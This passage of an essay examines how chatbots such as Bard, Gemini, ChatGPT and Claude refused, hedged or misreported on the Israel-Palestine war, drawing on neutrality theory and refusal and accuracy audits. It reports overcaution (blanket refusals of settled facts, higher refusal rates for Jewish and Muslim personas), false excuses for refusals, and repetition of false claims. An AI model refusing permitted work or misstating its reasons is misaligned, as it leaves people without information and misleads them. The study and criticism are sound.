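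The word "truths" fits less well for Israel's conduct, because many statements about the war are contested labels or verdicts. Declining to say whether Israel's campaign is justified is not a refusal to acknowledge a truth in the way that declining to say what happened on 7 October is. The ADL also found anti-Israel bias in the answers that GPT and Claude did give about the war. Like King and colleagues on the other side, it objects both to what chatbots leave out and to much of what they say.

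### Who lists Hamas, and who should call it terrorist

"Is Hamas a terrorist organization?" can be a question about law, events or morals, and a chatbot can answer the first two without much difficulty. The United States, the European Union, Israel, Canada and Britain all list Hamas. Russia and China do not, and Hamas was not on the UN Security Council's sanctions list at the time of the attack. Some lists have changed, so a good answer says who lists Hamas and as of what date. Britain banned only Hamas's military wing until 2021, when it extended the ban to the whole organisation, and New Zealand did the same in 2024.

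Hamas's actions on 7 October are also a matter of record. Its members killed civilians in their homes and at a music festival and took others hostage. In June 2024 a UN commission of inquiry found that Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups had committed war crimes that day, and that Israeli forces had committed war crimes in Gaza. A chatbot can report that Hamas deliberately killed civilians, and that the laws of war forbid this, without judging whether "terrorist" is the right word for the whole organisation.

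ChatGPT took roughly this approach when it answered Schneider's question by listing governments that consider Hamas a terrorist organization. Fox News, which had objected to Bard's silence, counted this as a successful answer and even presented it as a "yes", although ChatGPT had only attributed the label to governments.

In October 2023 British politicians, including the defence secretary, Grant Shapps, attacked the BBC for calling Hamas fighters "militants". John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, replied that "terrorist" was a loaded word and that it was not the BBC's job to tell people whom to support and whom to condemn. The BBC reported that the British government and others called Hamas terrorist, but it would not use the word in its own voice. Many British Jews and Israelis heard that as a refusal to condemn a massacre. Later that month, after talks with the Board of Deputies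 of British Jews, the BBC stopped using "militants" as its standard description and said it would describe Hamas, where possible, as a group that the British government and others had banned as terrorist.

The dispute is a useful parallel because the BBC, like a chatbot, serves people on both sides. Its final position was close to ChatGPT's answer. But its defence of withholding one word doesn't justify Bard's refusal, because the BBC still reported the attack at length and interviewed survivors, while Bard withheld the entire subject. Nobody would have called a broadcaster impartial for not covering 7 October at all.

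The dispute also shows that attribution has limits. Some people want a public institution to condemn Hamas in its own name, and even an accurate list of governments will not satisfy them. Whether a chatbot should condemn anyone is a separate question from whether it should provide the list.

### Gemini's answer about sexual violence

A hedged answer can draw the same charge as a refusal. On 22 February 2024, researchers at the Media Research Center asked Gemini whether rape had occurred on 7 October. According to NewsBusters, Gemini replied that the allegations were serious and deserved investigation, but had not been "independently verified", and that there were "competing narratives". It added that some people thought the allegations credible while others thought them politically motivated, and advised considering all sides.

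The evidence was already considerable. The New York Times, Haaretz, The Guardian and CNN had reported on it, and the day before Gemini's reply the Association of Rape Crisis Centers in Israel had published a 39-page report describing rapes at several of the places Hamas attacked. On 4 March Pramila Patten, the UN envoy on sexual violence in conflict, found reasonable grounds to believe that rape and gang rape had taken place in several locations. She also judged some specific allegations to be unfounded, and did not establish how many people were attacked. Gemini made the crime itself sound like a matter of opinion, whereas a careful answer in February would have reported substantial evidence of rape, uncertainty about its scale and continuing investigations.

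This resembles ChatGPT's reply in October 2023 that justice for Palestinians was a "complex and highly debated issue". In both cases, the people concerned were asking about something fundamental, and the chatbot treated their claim as one view among several. Gemini's mention of political motives gave many Israelis another reason to be angry, because it repeated a suspicion that Hamas's defenders had raised about the victims. Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure also covers Gemini's reply, since it includes erasing an event or an experience as well as a people.

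NewsBusters' headline calls Google's response an apology, but in the statement it quotes, Google admits that Gemini "missed the mark" without using the word "sorry" or "apologise". Google's plan to send more people to Google Search would stop Gemini from giving another bad answer, but Gemini would then deflect questions instead of hedging. The rape crisis centres had already objected to silence, warning in their report that people who deny Hamas's sexual crimes or stay silent about them would "be remembered accordingly".

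The complaint about hedging continued in March 2026, when the ADL tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in English and Persian. Jewish Insider reports that in Persian the chatbots hedged on or missed antisemitic framing that they rejected outright in English. The questions were about antisemitism, not Hamas, but the ADL objected for a similar reason, because answering a slur with "opinions differ" leaves it unchallenged.

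### Whether refusing to discuss a group stigmatises it

Some researchers argue that refusals can harm the group a question mentions by treating its name as a sign of danger. If they are right, refusals could harm Jews and Muslims, and Israelis and Palestinians alike.

In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) tested this with religion. They told seven models to adopt a persona, such as a devout Muslim or a "cultural" Jew (one who identifies with the heritage but does not practise). They then described one of 7,586 events from a survey, such as the death of a grandmother, and asked which emotion the person would mainly feel. Nothing in the task concerned politics, and most of the events were ordinary.

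Llama 2 13B, a Meta model released in 2023, refused 56 per cent of these prompts for Jewish personas and 32 per cent for Muslim ones. The rates for Catholics, Hindus and Protestants were between 6 and 9 per cent, and the Llama 2 models almost never refused for personas without a religion. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues call this stigmatisation and suggest that the training data mentions Judaism and Islam largely in connection with hatred and conflict, so the models came to associate the religions themselves with harmful content. A Jewish user would learn from such a refusal that the chatbot could not discuss her grief, even though it could discuss a Catholic's.

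When the models did answer, Llama 3 8B overwhelmingly gave Jews the emotion "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, and the Llama 2 models mostly gave them shame. Refusing to assign one emotion to every Jew would have been better than either answer. A refusal can therefore avoid a stereotype or impose a stigma, and the user can't tell which the model is doing. But the models refused much more often for two religions than for the rest, which is still hard to justify.

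Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in requests that chatbots plainly should refuse. They adapted prompts from an existing dataset, WildGuardMix, into 800 hostile templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that a group does not deserve education or healthcare, and inserted the names of 41 groups in turn. Among religious groups, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Because the requests were hostile, the higher refusal rates protected Jews and Muslims, and Taoists had more reason to object.

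The same training may produce both results, because a model that learns caution from abuse of Jews and Muslims can also refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews and 12 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. In an example about pride in being Jewish, the related Llama 3 8B declined because its reply might seem discriminatory. In *We Don’t Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund studied stories that models wrote in Swedish and English and likewise concluded that safety measures may treat any discussion of identity as "inappropriate".

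The spillover can be avoided, though. GPT-4o refused none of the persona prompts in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' test, yet in another test it refused hostile requests about Jews and Muslims more often than those about other religions. Although the tests differ, together they suggest that a model can protect a group from abuse and still talk about its members normally. Llama 3 70B also refused almost none of the persona prompts (0.04 per cent for Jews and 0.03 per cent for Muslims), so the high refusal rates came mainly from older or smaller models.

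Religion is an imperfect proxy for the two sides of this conflict. Some Palestinians are Christians, about a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs, and most Jews and Muslims live in neither Israel nor Palestine. Khorramrouz and Levy did vary nationality, but their Middle Eastern groups were Egyptians, Turks and Iranians. Testing "Israeli" and "Palestinian" the same way, with both harmless and hostile prompts, would show whether either word alone makes a model more likely to refuse.

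## Whether refusing to answer is neutral

A company that blocks every question about Israel and Palestine can say that it has taken neither side. Its critics reply that blocking is also a choice, and that it helps one side more than the other. The company and its critics often mean different things by "neutral". Political philosophers have tried to separate these meanings in a long debate about whether governments should stay neutral between their citizens' ideas of a good life.

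### Three meanings of neutrality

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that people are neutral in a conflict only if they could affect how the parties fare, they help or hinder both equally, and they act as they do because the effect is equal (quoted in Iwasa, *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, 2010). He argued that governments could not meet this standard, or even come close to it.

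In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes kinds of neutrality by whether they concern a government's intention, its policy, or the policy's effects. *Neutrality of aim* means that the government is not trying to make one way of life more successful than another. *Neutrality of effect* means that the policy does not in fact make one more successful than its rivals. Patten adds *neutrality of treatment*, which means that the policy itself gives each the same help or hindrance, regardless of the policy's aim or effects.

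In one of his examples, a local authority opens a public field to any group that signs up. Plenty of people want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever make up a game. The authority has treated the two groups alike, but the effects are very unequal. In another example, a government taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and the goods used in a rival way of life at 25 per cent. This is unequal treatment even if the government only wants the money and nobody changes their habits.

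Aims are the hardest of the three to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that officials' aims are not always visible and that they may have several at once. The same is true of companies, so it makes more sense to test a chatbot on what outsiders can observe:

1. Does it treat both parties to the conflict alike?
2. Does it treat comparable conflicts alike?
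3. Do both parties bear similar effects?

The first two tests concern treatment, and the third concerns effect. The second test also gives some indirect evidence about aim, because a company that restricts discussion of one war but not another presumably had a reason, though not necessarily a wish to help either party.

### Applying the tests to Bard and Gemini

Bard refused questions about both Israel and Palestine in October 2023, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because it would summarise the war in Ukraine. Bard treated Israelis and Palestinians alike, but it gave both of them less than it gave Ukrainians and Russians.

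A policy that fails a test of neutrality can still be defensible. Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh. Google's worry about errors in breaking news could be one of those reasons, but it doesn't justify refusing to answer questions about settled facts.

People can also disagree about which conflicts are comparable, since the war in Gaza divided Western governments far more than the war in Ukraine did. Critics who pick a comparison after seeing the chatbot's answers can usually find one that makes the company look bad. They would be fairer if they chose several conflicts in advance, such as those in Ukraine, Sudan and Kashmir, and asked the chatbot the same types of question about each.

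In early 2024, Gemini gave Israel's location but not Palestine's, so it fails the first test. As in Patten's tax example, the treatment was unequal whether or not Google intended it.

Google could have repaired that failure by answering questions about Palestine or by refusing questions about Israel again. Either change would have satisfied the first test, which is a weakness of the test. Iwasa describes a similar problem with numbers. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6. A government that supplies 1 is five units away from each of them, so it is neutral. Then a third citizen arrives who wants 1, and the same policy now favours her. Iwasa observes that the government could get closer to neutrality by supplying 1,000 units. Nobody wants that amount, but it is 1,004, 994 and 999 units away from what the three citizens want, so it misses them all by nearly the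 same distance.

A blanket refusal is neutral in the sense that it treats everyone evenly, but it does so by giving all of them something far from what they asked for. A company that wants to defend it therefore needs a better argument than even treatment.

### The case for saying nothing

There are better arguments for refusing. A technology company has no standing to judge a war, since nobody elected it and, unlike a court, it can't summon witnesses and has no duty to hear both sides. Its mistakes would also spread unusually far. A slanted newspaper columnist competes with other columnists, while hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, mostly in private conversations where no opponent can reply. And a chatbot that declines to say who is to blame, unlike one that names the wrong party, has told nobody anything false, and the user can still ask someone else.

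Universities have developed this position further than anyone. In 1967 a committee under the law professor Harry Kalven wrote the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report*, which calls a university "the home and sponsor of critics" but not a critic itself. The committee reasoned that a university cannot adopt a political position by majority vote without censuring the members who disagree. It therefore set a heavy presumption against collective statements on current issues, with exceptions when society threatens free inquiry and, in rare cases, when the university's property or funding conflicts with paramount social values. One member, the economist George Stigler, objected to the second exception.

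Few universities copied Chicago's neutrality policy until this war, and Reason reports that only eight institutions had one before 7 October 2023. Universities then came under pressure to make statements about the Hamas attack and, later, Israel's invasion of Gaza. Harvard announced in May 2024 that it would stop commenting on matters outside its core function, and the University of Pennsylvania and Cornell followed, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Domino effect’ of US colleges embracing institutional neutrality*. Heterodox Academy's *The Rising Tide of Institutional Statement Neutrality* counts at least 148 institutions in the United States and Canada that had adopted such policies by the end of that year.

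Heterodox Academy, which had campaigned for these policies, counts adopters generously. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, another campaign group, lists only 30 because it counts a whole university system as one adopter, according to The College Fix. The idea has also spread to Britain, where a free speech group found that 18 per cent of 178 universities had formally committed to neutrality, according to Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace ‘political neutrality’* (2026).

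This is a useful precedent because the universities faced the same problem as the chatbot companies, over the same war. When a university issued a statement about one group's dead, people compared it with what the university had said, or had not said, about the other's. A rule against all such statements ends these comparisons.

### Where the university analogy breaks down

A university that issues no statement about Gaza still teaches the history of Israel, the origins of Hamas and the laws of war. The Kalven committee paired institutional neutrality with the fullest freedom for professors and students to take part in politics, and with the university's obligation to provide a forum for candid discussion of public issues. A blanket refusal has no such complement, because the chatbot withholds facts as well as judgments. A university would be doing the same if it responded to the war by closing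 its Middle East department.

The comparison works better if the company corresponds to the university and the chatbot to its teaching. The Kalven Report would not stop a lecturer from showing students where Gaza is on a map. Similarly, Google would make no statement about the war, while its chatbot would explain what had happened and what people disagreed about.

A chatbot is not much like a professor either, though. A student who dislikes one lecturer's views can take a course with another, and a good university employs people who disagree. A chatbot gives one company's answers in every conversation, which is a reason for it to be more reserved than a professor about who is to blame for the war.

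The committee's own reason for silence applies less well to a chatbot, because its users are not members of an institution that speaks in their name. Google's employees are members of one, and some would certainly object if the company gave a verdict on the war. But they would have no similar complaint if Bard reported the date of the Hamas attack. The analogy therefore supports withholding verdicts, and perhaps refusing to adopt a contested label as the chatbot's own, but not withholding settled facts.

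The University of Chicago has been criticized despite its silence. The Chicago Maroon, its student newspaper, reports that during campus protests students and faculty complained that a related document, the university's principles on free expression, let administrators avoid difficult questions. Many Palestinians and Israelis make a similar complaint about chatbots.

### What silence leaves in place

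The main objection to silence is that it favours whichever account the user already believes or finds next. Iwasa retells an example by the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children each ask their father to take their side. The father knows that if he stays out, the older and stronger child will win. Raz held that a father who stays out is neutral but unfair to the weaker child. On that view, someone can accept that a chatbot's refusal is neutral and still think it wrong.

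It is not obvious who the weaker child is here. Israel is much stronger militarily, but a chatbot's silence affects what people believe, and the dominant account of the war differs between Cairo and Texas. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer two users, one who has seen only videos claiming that Hamas killed no civilians on 7 October, and another who has heard only that the Gaza death toll is invented. The first user is left with a falsehood about Israeli victims, and the second with one about Palestinian victims. Whether Israelis or Palestinians lose more overall depends on how many users of each kind there are and what they read afterwards. Nobody appears to have measured this, so there is no good evidence on whether Bard or Gemini passed the third test.

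A defender of refusal could say that the chatbot did not create these false beliefs, and that failing to help someone is not the same as hindering them. In another of Raz's examples, Uruguay has no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia while they are at war, but it could supply a product that is useful to both and scarce in only one. If withholding the product counts as hindering the country that lacks it, Uruguay has to start supplying that country to stay neutral. But starting to supply a country in the middle of a war is usually considered a breach of neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline used to judge what counts as helping or hindering, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

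The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' reasonable expectations can provide the baseline. This counts against Google, because a chatbot that answers geography questions about nearly every other country has given people reason to expect an answer about Israel or Palestine. Refusing is therefore more like cutting off a regular customer than declining a new one. Iwasa objects that people's expectations differ even in the same circumstances. For example, Google called Bard an experiment in 2023, and some users would have expected little from it.

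Raz also distinguished *narrow* from *comprehensive* neutrality. Narrow neutrality covers only what the parties want because of the conflict, such as weapons, while comprehensive neutrality covers everything relevant to it, including food. A country that keeps selling food to one side can therefore be narrowly neutral. For a chatbot, a request for a leaflet attacking Israel or the Palestinians is like a request for weapons, while a question about the population of Ramallah is more like a request for food, since people would ask it in peacetime. A developer could refuse to write such leaflets for either side and still answer ordinary questions. Some requests are hard to classify, because in this conflict even a place name can be used against one side, but it is hard to argue that every question on the subject is like a request for weapons.

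Defenders of silence can make a strong reply to the objection about effects: answers don't have equal effects either. An accurate account of 7 October damages Hamas's reputation and an accurate account of the destruction in Gaza damages Israel's, but there is no reason to expect the damage to be equal. Patten rejects neutrality of effect as a standard for governments on similar grounds, because almost no policy would meet that standard. Even basic legal freedoms make it harder for unpopular ways of life to survive, and liberals do not think they owe anyone compensation for that.

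This reply works against anyone who demands exactly equal effects, but it doesn't show that refusing is the neutral default, because it applies equally to refusing and answering. A developer still has to compare the effects of each and decide which are easier to justify. Harm to one party from an accurate answer seems easier to defend, at least for settled facts, because it comes from people learning about something that happened, whereas harm from a refusal comes from people not learning it. This advantage is smaller for long answers about the history of the conflict, where a developer can slant the account by choosing which true facts to include.

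### How refusal compares with other approximations

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies this philosophical debate to language models. It argues that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are a political position too, and cites Iwasa for the claim that inaction favours the stronger side. It also argues that neutrality is technically difficult, because the training text and the people who rate a model's replies introduce biases. Because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

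They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, borrowing Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Iwasa reads Raz as more pessimistic about governments. They propose eight techniques, four of which apply to a single reply, and judge each by five criteria, including fairness (impartial treatment of all viewpoints) and user agency (the user's freedom to get the information they choose).

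| Technique | Utility | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Avoidance: a related reply that does not answer | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reasonable pluralism: all reasonable viewpoints | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Output transparency: a possibly biased answer, labelled as such | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Every technique passes three of the five criteria, so the table does not rank them. Its entries are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Refusal passes on clarity because users can easily tell that the model has refused, though they may not know why if it gives a false excuse, as Bard did.

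The mark for fairness is also conditional. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing on only one side, as Gemini did with Palestine, can bias the system as a whole. They also warn that refusing can do harm by withholding information, for example if it keeps members of a minority from learning their rights.

Their definitions help explain why refusal so easily looks fair. They write refusal as *M*(*x*) = ∅, meaning that the system *M* returns nothing for the question *x*. One of their standards for a whole system, *uniform neutrality*, is *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), meaning that the reply stays about the same whether the question comes with background details *K* or *L*. A system that refuses in both cases meets this standard because both replies are empty.

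Fisher and colleagues do not recommend refusing political questions in general. In their example decision procedure, a model that cannot give a balanced overview should try offering partial information or avoiding the question before refusing outright. When they tested models, they counted refusal as the right response to highly harmful questions and to conspiracy theories raised in bad faith. For questions about voting and universal rights, they wanted a direct answer.

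The results on rights are relevant to the complaints of October 2023, when ChatGPT hedged on whether Palestinians deserve justice. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions. GPT-4o answered 64.6 per cent of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. A model that hedges about everyone's rights treats people more evenly than one that hedges only about Palestinians' rights, but it still hedges where the researchers thought it had no reason to. Both models are now old. GPT-4o also classified the replies, and a human check of a small sample agreed with its classifications only 75 per cent of the time.

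### Uneven caution about governments

A chatbot can fail the second test even without a topic block if its underlying model is more cautious about some governments than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found this uneven caution in several current models. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. It tested the models in March 2026 and published the study in July.

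The board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked ten models from six companies to write a protest flyer and a satirical poem about four targets in each place, including a named leader and the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones.

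The average conceals large differences between models, as this selection shows:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The last three models pass the second test on these prompts. GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of the requests and the other two refused none, so a developer does not have to choose between treating governments evenly and answering. The first four models fail because they gave less help with criticism of governments that punish their critics, even though the board sent its requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. A person in Brisbane who wanted a flyer against the Saudi government would have had less help than one who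 wanted a flyer against the British government.

Some models also cited even-handed rules that they did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia. In one refusal, it replied that it could not write one about him or any other specific political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

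The Oversight Board could not establish the cause, but it suggests that biased training data, later training, companies' worries about liability or some combination of these may be responsible. Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for free speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. This suggests that refusals may depend on how sensitive a subject is as well as on a place's laws. The differences also disappeared when the board asked for yes-or-no opinions on governments and leaders, with the models refusing 41 per cent of the time for both groups.

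The board tested the models through an API with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off, so its figures apply to the models and not to the apps built on them. It also counted some evasive replies as refusals, such as a satirical poem that contained no criticism.

The ten places did not include Israel or the Palestinian territories, so the study contains no direct evidence about this conflict, and the pattern may not hold here. A model that followed it would be readier to write a flyer against Benjamin Netanyahu than one against Hamas, because Hamas and the Palestinian Authority have both detained critics, while Israelis criticise their government constantly. But in 2024 Gemini went against the pattern when it condemned Russia, which jails people for criticising its war, and refused to condemn Israel's war in Gaza. Researchers could easily run the board's two prompts on the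 Israeli government, the Palestinian Authority and Hamas.

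## What refusal costs people who need facts, and what wrong answers cost

A chatbot can treat both sides of the conflict alike and still fail the person who asked. They may go without a fact they need because it didn't answer, or they may believe, repeat or act on a wrong answer.

### Who asks chatbots about the conflict

About 10 per cent of Americans now get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Among news consumers under 25 worldwide, the share is closer to 15 per cent. A 2025 survey of 48 countries put weekly use across all ages at 7 per cent, as cited in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. These surveys cover news in general and don't show how many people ask about Israel and Palestine.

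There is some direct evidence that people ask chatbots about the conflict. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about whatever they liked. The conversations took place between 22 November and 22 December 2023, a few weeks after the Hamas attack. When the researchers sorted the opening prompts by topic, the conflict formed one of 22 clusters, alongside recipes, travel and job hunting. Together the clusters held 70 per cent of the prompts, an average of about 3 per cent each.

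The dataset probably overstates everyday interest in the conflict. The researchers asked each participant to spend two of their six conversations on something controversial, and the conflict came up significantly more often in those. All the participants also spoke English, which leaves out many of the people closest to the war.

Many people ask about Israel and Palestine for ordinary reasons. A student may need the date of an armistice for an essay, and a teacher may want a short explanation of Hamas for a class of fourteen-year-olds. A journalist on deadline may need to know which governments list Hamas as a terrorist organisation. An aid worker may want to know which crossing into Gaza is open. A woman in Chicago with a brother in Khan Younis or a cousin in Sderot may want to know what was hit overnight.

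### What a refused user loses

When a chatbot refuses to give a settled fact, the user usually loses a minute, because any atlas or encyclopedia shows where Gaza is. The refusal does more harm to a pupil whose school allows only one chatbot, or to anyone who takes it as a sign that the question was improper.

Refusals can do much more harm when people need facts that change. These facts are scattered across many sources and soon go out of date, and the people who need them may be frightened or in a hurry. But wrong answers about them are also the most dangerous. If a chatbot wrongly lists a closed crossing as open, an aid worker who drives there is worse off than one who got a refusal and called a colleague.

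When a chatbot refuses to discuss a contested label, the journalist loses a list of which governments use it and perhaps an explanation of why they disagree, which a partisan website is unlikely to give fairly. People who want a verdict on who is to blame for the war lose least, since opinions on that are easy to find. They lose more if the chatbot also withholds what courts and investigators have found.

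Users seem to dislike refusals. In the PRISM study, participants rated replies from up to four models to each opening prompt. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals such as "Sorry I cannot engage" lowered ratings significantly, while disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them by less. The analysis combined all subjects, and the reply features it covered, including length and formatting, explained only 6 per cent of the variation in ratings.

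The participants could usually compare a refusal with other models' answers, whereas most people who use an app see only the refusal. A low rating also doesn't show whether the person would have asked again, looked elsewhere or given up. The harm depends more on what people do after a refusal than on how annoyed they are, and what they do probably differs between a student with an essay due and someone who hasn't heard from family in Gaza for two days.

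A chatbot that deflects a question at least suggests somewhere else to look, as Google's did by pointing people to Google Search. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared six chatbots with search engines. They wrote 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

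The chatbots let a false story pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though a search engine needed only one relevant link on its first page that did not uncritically repeat the falsehood to pass. The AI summaries that search engines show above their links did worse than the links.

A chatbot that sends a user to a search engine may therefore be pointing them to a less reliable source that is also partly written by AI. Google's AI summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the false story most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

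The ranking could differ for questions about Gaza, and it has changed over time. In November 2023, a user would have learned more from a link to current news reports than from Bard's account of the war.

### Accuracy as chatbots stopped refusing

The best argument for refusing is that chatbots often get the news wrong. NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots with ten false claims that are spreading online. It puts each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

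NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that from August 2024 to August 2025, the share of prompts that chatbots did not answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, while the share in which they repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off. Once chatbots could search the web, they stopped declining questions about recent events and began to draw on unreliable sites, some of which propagandists had set up for chatbots to use.

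The table also includes NewsGuard's June 2025 audit and the July audit in its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two Augusts, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two columns.

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
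| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Correct replies also rose between the two Augusts, from 51 to 65 per cent. In effect, of every 31 prompts that chatbots had left unanswered, 14 received a correct reply and 17 a false one.

In July, chatbots rarely refused, but they repeated false claims only slightly more often than in August 2024 and debunked far more of them. This is evidence against the idea that fewer refusals must mean more falsehoods, though comparing two single months can mislead because NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit and some are harder than others. By January 2026 the rate of false claims was a little over 28 per cent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

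The differences between chatbots were also larger than the change in their average over the year. In August 2025, when none of them refused, Claude repeated 10 per cent of the false claims, Gemini 17 per cent and Inflection's chatbot 57 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Chatbots can evidently avoid repeating most falsehoods without refusing to answer. NewsGuard did not call for the refusals to return, and said that they had "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

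The EBU and BBC study asked more ordinary questions and got a different result. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists checked 2,709 replies and found a significant problem in 45 per cent, most often with the sources. Significant problems with accuracy appeared in 20 per cent. The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, including extra questions that some broadcasters added.

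The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the two rounds of BBC data. Refusals fell from 13 to one, and 12 of the original 13 had come from Gemini. Replies with any significant problem also fell, from 51 to 37 per cent, and those with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The samples were small (362 replies and then 237), and the BBC had moved from paid to free versions of some chatbots.

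The two sets of results are compatible because the questions differed. NewsGuard starts with claims it knows to be false and often pushes the chatbot towards them, while the broadcasters used questions that their audiences had typed into search engines. NewsGuard's results are therefore a better guide to how chatbots respond to questions about a rumour from Gaza, and the broadcasters' results are a better guide to how they respond to requests for background.

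The broadcasters' results also varied greatly with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9 per cent of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The figure was 40 per cent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which asks about a contested label, and 47 per cent for the number of people killed in the Myanmar earthquake. The earthquake had happened about two months earlier, so its death toll was changing far less than Gaza's does during heavy fighting. Some of these problems were missing context or opinion presented as fact, so the percentages don't measure factual errors alone.

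Outdated facts were among the most common errors. After Pope Francis died, Copilot's reply to the Dutch broadcaster named him as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake about a ceasefire.

Users may not notice wrong answers. Some of the journalists needed several hours to check a single reply, and Stanford HAI reports that about a third of American adults who get news from chatbots struggle to tell true claims from false ones. The EBU report attributes part of the problem to the chatbots' overconfidence. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when "we don't know" would have been accurate.

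The toolkit that the EBU published with the study lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault, and the broadcasters did not conclude that chatbots should refuse more. When the Norwegian broadcaster asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the biggest news stories in Norway, Copilot replied that the topic was "off-limits".

Chatbots still make mistakes about wars. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, sometimes after the charity had published articles about those claims.

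### Different death tolls in Arabic and Hebrew

Christoph Steinert, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, and Daniel Kazenwadel, a physicist at the University of Konstanz, repeatedly asked ChatGPT in Arabic and Hebrew how many people had died in each of 50 randomly chosen airstrikes, including an Israeli strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp in August 2014. The death tolls averaged 34 per cent higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, according to the University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*.

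In Arabic, ChatGPT also mentioned civilian casualties from Israeli strikes on Gaza more than twice as often as in Hebrew, and it mentioned children being killed six times as often. The researchers found the same pattern for Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets, with higher numbers in Kurdish than in Turkish. ChatGPT was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened when they asked in the attacker's language.

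The study appeared in November 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the models available then, so the 34 per cent figure may no longer hold. Later research has found related differences between languages on other subjects. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. According to NPR, a more recent study in Nature found that models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

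If ChatGPT gave 100 deaths in Hebrew and 134 in Arabic for the same strike, at least one figure was wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which, or whether both were. A Hebrew speaker and an Arabic speaker could each ask the chatbot in good faith and come away more certain that the other side was lying about how many people died.

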